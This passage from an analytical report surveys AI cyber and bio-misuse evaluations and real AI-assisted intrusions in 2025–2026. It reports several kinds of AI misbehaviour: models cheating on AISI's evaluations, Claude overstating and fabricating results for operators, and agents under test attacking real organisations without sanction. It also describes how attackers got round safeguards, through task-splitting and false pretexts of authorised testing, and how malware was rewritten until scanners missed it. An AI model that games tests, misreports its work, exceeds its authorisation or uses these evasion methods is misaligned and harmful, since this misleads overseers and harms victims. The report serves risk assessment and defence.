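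An attacker also needs materials. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, and SecureBio tested whether Claude models could design a way around this screening. The models could design sequences that would assemble correctly or sequences that would evade screening, but none could design sequences that did both. The test didn't cover the other steps in placing an order, such as convincing a supplier that the customer was legitimate. It also assumed that the supplier screened its orders, and an attacker who used one that didn't would have no screening to evade, with or without AI.

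Release is the hardest step to study because nobody can safely test whether a novice could carry it out. Evaluators therefore rely on written answers and expert judgement. OpenAI's written questions cover release as one of five stages in creating a biological threat, and ChatGPT agent scored above 20% on every stage. Anthropic uses a probabilistic model to estimate how uplift in its tests would translate into the real world, and acknowledges that it is unsure of the answer.

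## Whole cyberattacks in tests, late 2025 to 2026

In mid-2025, AI could help with every main step of an intrusion, but a person usually had to carry the results from one step to the next. By April 2026, a model had taken over a simulated company network from start to finish without that help, and in September OpenAI concluded that one of its models met the company's highest cyber threshold. But the simulated network had no defenders, and avoiding detection is still one of the models' weaker skills.

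### A simulated company network

A cyber range lets evaluators watch a whole attack without harming anyone. Specialists build it with weaknesses that lead from one machine to the next. AISI's main range, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of a network). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the attack as a 32-step chain and estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

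The model starts with access to the network, so the range leaves out the phishing email or stolen password that often comes first. The model has to explore the network and exploit what it finds until it controls everything or uses up its 100 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). AISI records how many steps the model completes.

Small mistakes matter much more in a long chain of steps than in a single puzzle. If a model had one try at each of 32 steps, and the same chance p of success every time, it would finish the chain with probability p³².

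| Chance of success at each step | Chance of finishing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 96% | 27% |
| 98.5% | 62% |

A model is more likely to succeed in a real run than in this calculation, because it can retry a failed command. Some steps are also harder than others. But the calculation shows how the number of completed attacks could stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly, even if models improved only gradually at each step.

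### From 16 steps to the whole chain

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. These figures imply that its seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps, slightly more than the average for Opus 4.6.

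AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

By July, four publicly released closed models had already completed the range. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, covered Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that was about to become open-weight. Kimi K3 completed the range once in ten attempts.

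| Model | Average steps, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Not given | 6 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank these models precisely. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from about 26% to 88%, so the newer Mythos Preview might have been no better than the first version on this range. The general improvement is much more certain, because several models from different companies now finish an attack that none could finish at the start of the year.

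The results also depend on how much computing evaluators pay for. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, and that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million. A run of that length cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6. At that price, a model that succeeded once in ten runs would cost about $850 per success, compared with $1,000 for 20 hours of an expert's time at the $50 an hour that Fang and colleagues assumed in 2024.

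An attacker may not have to start again after every failure. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model building on the progress a different model had made on a target, which saved time and money. A company that only partly repairs the damage from one attack could therefore make the next one easier.

### An attack on industrial controls

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, covers operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment in places such as factories and power stations. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete it, even though it has far fewer steps than the 32-step range. The newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete it.

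The earlier failure is weak evidence about the model's skill with industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-style systems that came first. The later success is stronger evidence, and it also makes it less likely that the newer version's better score on The Last Ones was luck. But it was one model on one simulated site, and real plants vary widely in their equipment and in how well they separate it from their office networks.

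### What happens when there are defences

AISI's ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model incurs no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. The ranges are also built with a path to the goal, which a real network might not have. AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's results that the model could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once it had access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

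*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University, is a more varied set of tests. One part measures how well an AI system breaks into a network from outside through 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. The other gives the system a foothold inside and measures how far it spreads through eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. Some of these networks have antivirus software or honeypots, which are decoys that alert the defenders when an intruder touches them.

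Of the six AI systems tested, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex did best:

| | Little or no guidance | More concrete hints |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking in through web applications | 16.1% | 33.0% |
| Spreading through the network | 31.7% | 46.3% |

GPT-5.5's lower score was for breaking into a system, which AISI's ranges do not test. Hints about where to look and what kind of flaw to expect roughly doubled that score, so much of the difficulty lay in finding the weakness. Even with the hints, it failed two-thirds of the tasks. The two sets of tests have different token and step limits, so these scores do not contradict GPT-5.5's three complete attacks on AISI's range.

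The agents also had trouble with defences. They set off honeypots and left warning signs, although some altered their attacks to get past protection on individual machines. Liu and colleagues concluded that these systems could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish. A real defender who notices a warning sign can disconnect a machine or change the passwords, and the model then has to find another route or lose what it has gained.

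Cheating is another reason to treat test scores with caution. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the flag may show some skill, but not necessarily the skill the evaluators wanted to measure.

### The 80% time horizon

AISI has few ranges, so it measures the speed of progress with a larger collection of narrower tasks. In each task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained set-up. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the time for the rest.

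Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. AISI uses this pattern to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model would complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes for the kind of tasks tested.

If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it has grown by a factor of

2^(t/d).

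In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, or growth of about 2.8 times a year. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. The revised estimate used models released since late 2024, when developers began releasing "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. Leaving out any one model would have kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

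Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not measure how much better, because it had too few difficult tasks. Only six took an expert eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth after AISI removed its usual limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

That limit makes old and new models comparable, but it also restricts the newest ones. Raising it to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' estimated horizon from roughly two hours to 14 hours. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the higher limit. If the same adjustment applied to the 4.7-month estimate, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months (4.7 / 1.6). People therefore disagree about how fast AI is improving at hacking partly because they disagree about how much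 computing a test should allow.

A determined attacker would not stop at 2.5 million tokens, so results with the larger allowance are the better guide to what the models can do. The smaller allowance is still useful for comparing a model with earlier ones.

### A jump or a long-standing trend?

In testimony to a US House subcommittee on 4 June, the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum used two kinds of evidence to argue that the new abilities followed a long-standing trend and were not a sudden jump (*The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole, 2026).

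The first was a forecast by researchers in early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. Most leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos Preview. Meserole described this as only slightly above the forecast, but when scores are near 100%, a small difference in score can mean a large difference in failure rate. The forecast implied failure on 13% of tasks, and Mythos Preview failed on 7%, about half as many. The test covers software engineering in general, so it is only indirect evidence about hacking.

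His other evidence was that AI had found flaws in real software. An AI system found one in SQLite in a 2024 contest run by DARPA, researchers at Berkeley used models to find 15 zero-days in spring 2025, and Google's Big Sleep had found about 20 flaws by that August. These examples show that AI had this ability before 2026. They are less useful for measuring how fast it improved, because the teams searched different software with different amounts of effort, and the testimony gives no comparable count for Mythos Preview.

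Meserole made a good case that policymakers should have expected this, but his claim that there was no sudden jump is weaker. On AISI's measure of hacking ability, the most direct in this debate, the two newest models were well above a trend that had already become steeper. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. The Frontier Model Forum's members include Anthropic and OpenAI, which may find it convenient if people see their latest models as a continuation of earlier progress.

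If gradual improvements at each step produce sudden gains in whole attacks, as in the calculation for a 32-step chain, then some of the disagreement comes from whether people look at individual steps or completed attacks. Completed attacks matter more to a company with weak defences.

### How far outsiders have confirmed Mythos Preview's abilities

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used set of hacking challenges. Anthropic was testing its own model, but AISI's independent tests also found it skilled at hacking. It succeeded on 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks, and no model could complete any of those tasks before April 2025. AISI also saw it find and exploit flaws by itself in controlled tests, when evaluators told it to and gave it network access.

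ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, which is a different skill from finding the flaw. It gives the model 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser, and records how far it gets with each. Some attempts only reach the faulty code or crash the program. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code they like. In the assessment of Kimi K3, the most capable models achieved arbitrary code execution for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

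This is good evidence that leading models can write serious exploits for known flaws. It is weaker evidence about undiscovered flaws, because the model is told where the weakness is. Evidence on undiscovered flaws comes from real software. During their tests, Liu and colleagues saw AI systems find flaws outside the planned set, including a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published an account of its security work with Anthropic in March 2026. That was a month before Mythos Preview was announced, so the account supports the general claim about leading models more than any claim about Mythos Preview in particular.

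Outsiders can check a claim about a single flaw fairly easily, because the software's maker can see whether the exploit works. A claim about the total number of serious flaws is much harder to check, because someone has to confirm each flaw, remove duplicates and decide how dangerous it would be on a system with its normal protections on. The outside tests therefore support the claim that Mythos Preview can find and exploit flaws more strongly than they support any estimate of how many it could find across the world's software.

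### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" designations

OpenAI reported rapid improvement before AISI saw a model complete a cyber range. The success rate in its internal capture-the-flag tests rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Particle News' *OpenAI flags rising cyber risk in next models*. The company warned that its next models might reach its High level of cyber capability.

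In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a model designed mainly for programming, as High, the level at which a model removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks. The designation was precautionary, like those for biology in 2025.

Critical requires much more. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* summarises the two ways for a model to qualify:

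- finding flaws and developing working zero-day exploits across hardened systems without human help
- devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

A hardened system is one its owners have made difficult to attack, for example by removing unnecessary software and restricting what each account can do.

In August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the company now believed the model met the threshold, after more evidence and additional evaluations. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level. The company released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later, with stronger safeguards and restrictions on its most powerful cyber tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work,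 including some unrelated to security.

The September designation is stronger evidence of arrival than the one in February, because OpenAI was saying what it believed the model could do. It was still a company's judgement about its own product, and outside testing gave a more mixed picture. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a security company compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

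| Type of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Irregular judged that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, because the model consistently found and exploited high-impact flaws in a range of targets. But it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

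That last result seems to conflict with the Critical designation, which is about hardened systems, but the two findings may be compatible. OpenAI refers to "many well-protected systems", which is a lower standard than full hardening, and assumes that the model has the right tools and access. OpenAI may also have used more computing power or better tools than Irregular did. Without an agreed definition of "hardened", outsiders cannot easily tell whether Astra met the Critical threshold or only came close.

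### Stealth, endurance and support

In 2026, models under test also targeted real organisations. In July, OpenAI models tried to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. AISI later disclosed that agents in one of its own evaluations had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

Models are still far from being able to replace a skilled criminal group or an intelligence service. Such an organisation has to stay undetected inside a well-defended network, perhaps for months. It needs servers, money to pay for them and a way to keep operating when defenders shut some of them down. It also has to coordinate many activities at once and change its methods as defenders learn to recognise them. AISI's ranges test hardly any of this.

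Stealth is the clearest weakness in the results. Astra was perfect on Irregular's other two types of task but succeeded at evasion only about half the time, hardly better than its predecessor. An intruder who has a 90% chance of escaping notice on each of ten risky actions has only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of completing all ten unnoticed. Poor stealth limits spies more than some criminals, because a single alert can make an espionage operation fail, while a ransomware gang may not mind being noticed once it has locked the victim's files.

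The other gap is endurance. The Last Ones takes an expert about 20 hours, but Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* points out that a real operation can take weeks or months. The longest autonomous operation it mentions is a recent intrusion that a swarm of agents kept up for several days. Over weeks, a model would have to keep track of what it had learned, detect when a stolen password had stopped working and avoid repeating its mistakes.

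AISI's trend gives a very rough idea of how long this gap might last. Suppose a serious operation takes ten skilled people three months, or about 4,800 hours of work. Starting from the 14-hour horizon of mid-2026, models would need between eight and nine more doublings:

log₂(4,800 / 14) ≈ 8.4

At 4.7 months per doubling, that would take about 40 months, until late 2029. At eight months it would take until early 2032, and at 2.9 months until mid-2028. The calculation assumes that the trend continues and that a long operation is just a longer puzzle. The second assumption is doubtful, because the puzzles involve no defenders and little need for stealth. However, several agents can work at the same time, so no single model would have to do all 4,800 hours.

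An attacker could benefit sooner. A criminal group that already has servers, money and a way into the victim's network can supply the missing parts and leave the rest of the intrusion to a model.

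## AI in real intrusions, August 2025 to November 2026

Criminals and spies used AI in intrusions before a model could complete an attack alone. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent against at least 17 organisations, though a person was still directing the operation. This was eight months before a model first took over AISI's simulated company network. By November 2026, Google had found a system that looked for a flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it without human approval.

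Almost all the public evidence comes from companies that sell AI, security products or both, and each sees only part of an attack. Anthropic can read what an attacker asked Claude to do, but knows less about what happened afterwards on the victim's network. Google's investigators often start with a hacked network or an attacker's server, and have to work out what AI contributed from the traces left there.

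### Extortion with a coding agent

Anthropic's August 2025 *Threat Intelligence Report* describes a criminal it calls GTG-2002, who used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. The criminal stole data and threatened to publish it, but did not lock the victims' files as a ransomware gang would. The targets included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

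Claude Code worked on every stage of the attacks. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, collected passwords, helped the criminal move through networks, disguised malware and sorted the stolen files. It then used the victims' financial records to suggest how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Demands started at $75,000 and occasionally exceeded $500,000.

The criminal supplied standing instructions, preferred methods and a false story about authorised security testing, but how closely they supervised the work is less clear. OODA Loop reported that Jacob Klein, head of threat intelligence at Anthropic, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". Three months later Anthropic wrote that people had remained "very much in the loop". Klein's statement suggests much more autonomy, though both could be true if Claude worked on every step while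 the criminal chose the next one.

Anthropic did not report whether anyone paid. If all 17 organisations had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, although this leaves out the harm from exposing people's medical and financial records. Outsiders could check little of this account, because Anthropic did not name the victims, and the ransom note and attack summaries it published were simulated examples.

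### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a much more ambitious operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, which would be about one target in six if a handful means five.

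The operators had built a framework that divided an attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to work for security companies carrying out defensive tests. People kept control at a few points:

| Stage | What Claude did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Which organisations to attack |
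| Reconnaissance | Mapped networks and listed their services, for several targets at once | When to move on to active exploitation |
| Exploitation | Found flaws, then wrote and tested exploits | Whether to use an exploit |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and other credentials and tested where they worked | Whether to use them, especially on sensitive systems |
| Stealing data | Searched databases and sorted files by intelligence value | What to take and keep |

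Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, though the share depends on how the work is measured. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes. People accounted for only about 3% to 5% of the working time in these examples, but for a much larger share of the decisions, because they approved each major escalation.

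If people did 10% to 20% of the work and staff time were the group's only limit, the same staff could still run five to ten times as many operations. The gain was probably smaller in practice, because Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. As with earlier models, such mistakes favour skilled attackers, who can recognise them.

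Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little evidence. The report names no victims and includes no malware samples, internet addresses or other technical traces that defenders could look for on their own networks. Some also doubted that the AI had done much that existing automated tools could not, and the group did rely mostly on standard open-source tools.

These complaints are fair. The attack ran at several operations per second, which Anthropic says proves that the model was working autonomously. An ordinary script can also work at that speed, so the pace is evidence of automation but not of judgement. Claude's choices about which credentials to try where and which files were valuable are better evidence of judgement, but only Anthropic holds the records of them. The company did share information with the authorities and affected organisations, so some outsiders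 may have been able to check parts of the account. Its admission that the model fabricated results also makes the account a little more believable, since a company promoting its product would have little reason to invent that.

Anthropic found signs that the group passed its access to other teams once the first intrusions had met their goals. People, rather than the AI, may therefore still have done the months of quiet spying that usually follow a successful break-in.

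### A zero-day that AI probably helped to find

Google's reports over the same period describe a slower start. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) covers malware that used AI to change its own behaviour while it ran. In February 2026, Google still described attackers as "beginning to show interest" in agents that could help them develop malware and tools. Anthropic had published its account of GTG-1002 three months earlier. The contrast suggests either that the campaign was unusual or that companies miss most of what happens on their competitors' models.

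The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems, and several well-known criminal groups were planning to use it against many victims at once. Google warned the tool's developer and thinks it may have prevented the attack. There was no known harm.

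Language models may be well suited to finding this kind of flaw. Fuzzers look mainly for crashes, and this flaw didn't crash the program. The developer had written an exception that contradicted the rule about the second check, and noticing the contradiction required understanding what the code was for. The exploit alone wasn't enough for the criminals, because an attacker still needed a valid username and password.

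Google had "high confidence" that the criminals had used AI to help find and exploit the flaw. It did not think they had used its own Gemini models, so it had no record of their conversations with a model and relied instead on the structure and content of the exploits. The code had far more explanatory comments than a criminal would normally write, a tidy textbook style and a severity score that the model had apparently invented.

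This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. A person could have spotted the contradiction and asked a chatbot to write much the same script. The distinction matters for the order in which capabilities arrive, because GPT-4 could already write code to exploit some known flaws in 2024, while finding a new flaw is a much rarer skill.

Google also saw state-backed groups use AI for more routine work. APT45, a group it links to North Korea, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. Google judged that the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI. A suspected Chinese group used agents to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology company and an East Asian security platform. Tedious work of this sort may help attackers more often than rare zero-days do.

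### Cloud credentials stolen in under six hours

In September 2026 Google described a theft from the second quarter of that year in which an attacker planned, built and ran a campaign in less than six hours. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports that investigators at Mandiant, Google's incident response unit, traced it to a suspected criminal looking for money.

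The attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them as a base for finding and stealing credentials elsewhere. The AI part was simple to assemble from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions prepared in advance. Without an operator, the agents scanned for targets, stole thousands of credentials, fixed their own errors and changed internet addresses.

People therefore supplied the first access, the goal and the playbook, and AI did most of the remaining work. The six hours exclude the original break-in and the time the attacker spent learning what to put in the instructions. Once an attacker has both the access and that knowledge, defenders may have only hours to respond. ITPro quotes a Google researcher who expects criminals to "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to".

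The number of credentials is a poor measure of harm, because many may have expired and a single working administrator credential could expose an entire company. To judge the damage, an outsider would need to know how many of the credentials still worked, what they gave access to and whether anyone used them.

### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. They involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one, a case of copying a model's abilities, involved Mythos Preview or another model in its most capable classes. The attackers therefore got their results with models less capable than the best available.

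Two of the cases give a sense of the range:

- A Russian state-linked espionage group, GTG-20006, used AI to register web domains, set up servers, send phishing emails and watch for victims who took the bait. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group had attacked, studied or planned to attack, including ministries, embassies and defence companies.
- Criminals broke into a company that provides online software and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also obtained more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which let a program act as a user who has already signed in. AI agents did nearly all the work in about 34 hours.

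The figures come from Hindustan Times' *Phishing, weapons and spying*. In the first case, the count of 20 organisations includes both victims and places the group had only considered, so it is a better guide to the group's ambitions than to its success. In the second case, the agents obtained about one set of tokens a minute for a day and a half, which would be hard for a small criminal group to match by hand. Suppliers make good targets because one break-in can lead to many customers, 200 in this case.

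According to The Indian Express' *Russian espionage, dissident monitoring and AI cyberattacks*, AI agents carried out several stages themselves in most of the cyber cases, while people set the targets and reviewed the results. The division of labour was roughly the same in GTG-1002, so an arrangement that was remarkable in November 2025 had become common among Anthropic's most serious cases. But Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, and it warns that they "aren't typical misuse". They are good evidence of what some attackers can do, but they can't be used to estimate how many can do it.

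The report also estimates uplift, meaning how much AI added to an operation's speed, scale and depth. These estimates rest on the investigators' judgement, because nobody can rerun a real crime without AI for comparison.

CyberScoop concluded from the report that AI had removed the skill advantage state hackers used to have over lone criminals. Anthropic's examples included a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits. In June, Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion after studying 832 accounts it had banned. The most dangerous users now stood out for how well they coordinated AI agents rather than for their technical skill.

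This probably goes too far. The accounts show what people asked Claude to do, so an expert who lets agents do the technical work may look no more skilled than an amateur. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, thinks well-resourced states still have an advantage in long, sophisticated operations against chosen targets, while AI makes ordinary crime easier (*Information Age*, "Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input").

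### Google finds exploit_agent

The system Google described in November, which it called exploit_agent, needed less human help than any of these. Google's analysts found it on a staging server (a machine where attackers prepare their tools) that the operator had left exposed to the internet.

Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a system that monitors popular web applications for security fixes announced by their makers. It compares the code before and after each fix to find the flaw, drafts an exploit and runs it. The system uses several language models, some from leading AI companies and some running on the operator's own machines.

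The system therefore targeted n-days rather than zero-days, as NDTV points out. A fix gives a strong clue about where to look, much like the published descriptions that GPT-4 relied on in Fang and colleagues' study. The new development is that the software went from the fix to the attack without a person approving the steps in between.

People still had to build the system, give it access to models and decide what to do with anything it stole. Files on the server suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in the code, one of which called the system a "pilot", were in Russian, but this shows at most that somebody involved could write the language. Google did not name a group or government.

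The server also held data stolen from victims, so this was more than an experiment. But Google did not show which exploit the attackers used to get that data, or whether exploit_agent had written that exploit. The server also contained scripts for guessing passwords, which the attackers could have used to steal some of the files without any new exploit. Google did not publish the number of victims.

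*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the case as an attack that AI ran with no human involved at any stage. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, made a narrower claim, telling Information Age that it was the first example Google had identified of an attacker using language models to automate finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to get in. Her claim covers only the early part of an intrusion, so it fits the published evidence better.

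Google's forecast supports the narrower reading. It expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of its November report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. That would be between February and May 2027, so Google evidently did not think exploit_agent already qualified.

### ARTEX and the spread of ready-made tools

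In GTG-1002 and exploit_agent, attackers used frameworks they had built or adapted. By autumn 2026, attackers could also download ARTEX, an open-source program for testing network security that a Chinese engineer had released in July. The user types a goal in plain language, and agents carry it out with whatever outside model the user connects. The engineer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies continued to circulate. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 exposed control panels.

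The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. Some attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists the main known cases:

| Attackers | What they attempted | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940, a China-aligned group | Access to more than 2,250 customer systems through the backup provider ConnectWise | At least 162 compromised |
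| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | Attacks on more than 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least nine compromised |
| A Chinese-speaking attacker | Attacks on three South Korean banks | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed |
| Seven suspects arrested in South Korea | Attacks on more than 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen, mostly with ARTEX |

The first two rows show how easily targets can be miscounted as victims. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* describes the ConnectWise attack as giving access to all 2,250 systems, while NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* describes attempted sign-ins. For Vapor Panda, The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* gives about 140 breaches in 11 days rather than nine. On the lower figures, attackers got into about 7% of their targets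 in the first case and 4% or 5% in the second. Those rates would be poor for a spy who needed to get into one particular ministry, but they are enough for an attacker who can try thousands of organisations at little cost.

The FBI says ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complicated operations. If so, it would be the clearest case yet of AI helping novices with cyber offence, but the four known cases do not show whether the claim is true. Two of them involve suspected state-aligned groups, which already had skilled staff. The South Korean arrests might be better evidence if the police publish what the suspects could do without the tool.

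The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said on 30 November that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving ARTEX and similar frameworks at federal agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, but did not say how many. CISA believes the tools let attackers use familiar methods against familiar flaws, but faster and on more targets at once (MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*).

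### Trading stealth for speed

Google found that current agent frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". Agents that try everything they can as fast as possible create unusual traffic, and the frameworks leave recognisable names and fragments of code behind. A defender who knows these signs has a good chance of noticing the attack.

For many attackers this is a sensible trade. Suppose a careful human intruder needs 200 hours, and the defenders have a 1% chance of stopping them in each hour. The intruder finishes with probability

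0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%.

A noisy agent might face a 10% chance of being stopped each hour but need only three hours:

0.9³ ≈ 73%.

Defenders are ten times as likely to stop the agent in any given hour, but it is still more than five times as likely to succeed. This result depends on the attacker being able to leave after three hours. A spy who wants to read a ministry's email for a year has to stay, and with a 10% chance of being stopped each hour, would almost certainly be stopped within two days.

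Some attackers have already avoided part of the trade-off. In the six-hour theft, the agents' traffic came from the first victim's own addresses, so it looked legitimate. Anthropic also found that a group resembling the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard used a system that detected when security software had caught its malware and rewrote the code until the software missed it (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Report Exposes Severe AI Misuse* (2026)).

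Evading a malware scanner may be easier for AI than other kinds of stealth, because the attacker can run the scanner and immediately see whether it detects the malware. An intruder gets no such feedback from a security analyst who has noticed something odd and is quietly watching. Google expects agents to become stealthier anyway, but they could get better at evading scanners well before they get better at evading people.

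### Whether any case reached high-impact harm

By the start of December 2026, no publicly documented intrusion had clearly met the threshold in the California and New York laws: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Three kinds of case came closest, or might seem to have done so.

The ARTEX thefts affected the most people. The 8.2 million records stolen in South Korea would amount to $1 billion in damage only if each caused an average loss of about $122. A record that leads to fraud could cause that much loss, but most stolen records probably don't lead to fraud, and the thefts were spread over more than 90 organisations. The August campaign against PaperCut print servers reached hundreds of organisations, but neither it nor the ARTEX thefts caused a known loss on the scale of $1 billion.

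Another possible case is an attack that disabled refrigeration at French supermarkets. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Iran had used "a Chinese model" in the attack, according to Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026). He offered no evidence, and Chinese state media denied it. An attack on food supplies is closer than password theft to the physical harm that the thresholds address, but without evidence that a model was used, it cannot count as a case of AI misuse.

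Losses above the financial threshold would not be enough on their own either. NDTV Profit reports that the FBI has blamed North Korea for a record $6 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. That is six times the threshold. North Korean hackers have used AI-generated recruiter profiles to get into other cryptocurrency companies, so it would not be surprising if they had used AI here too. But the FBI's attribution does not show that AI played a part, let alone that the thieves would have failed without it.

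People approved the main steps of GTG-1002, so it might not meet the laws' test of acting without meaningful human oversight, however much damage it did. Of the known cases, exploit_agent comes closest to meeting that test, but nobody has shown how much harm it caused.

Espionage is hard to measure against the bar in any case, because stolen secrets can do great damage to a country without measurable financial losses or casualties. GTG-1002 got into major technology companies and government agencies, and if it took something important, the public may not find out for years.

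## Biological, chemical and conventional weapons in trials and real cases, 2026

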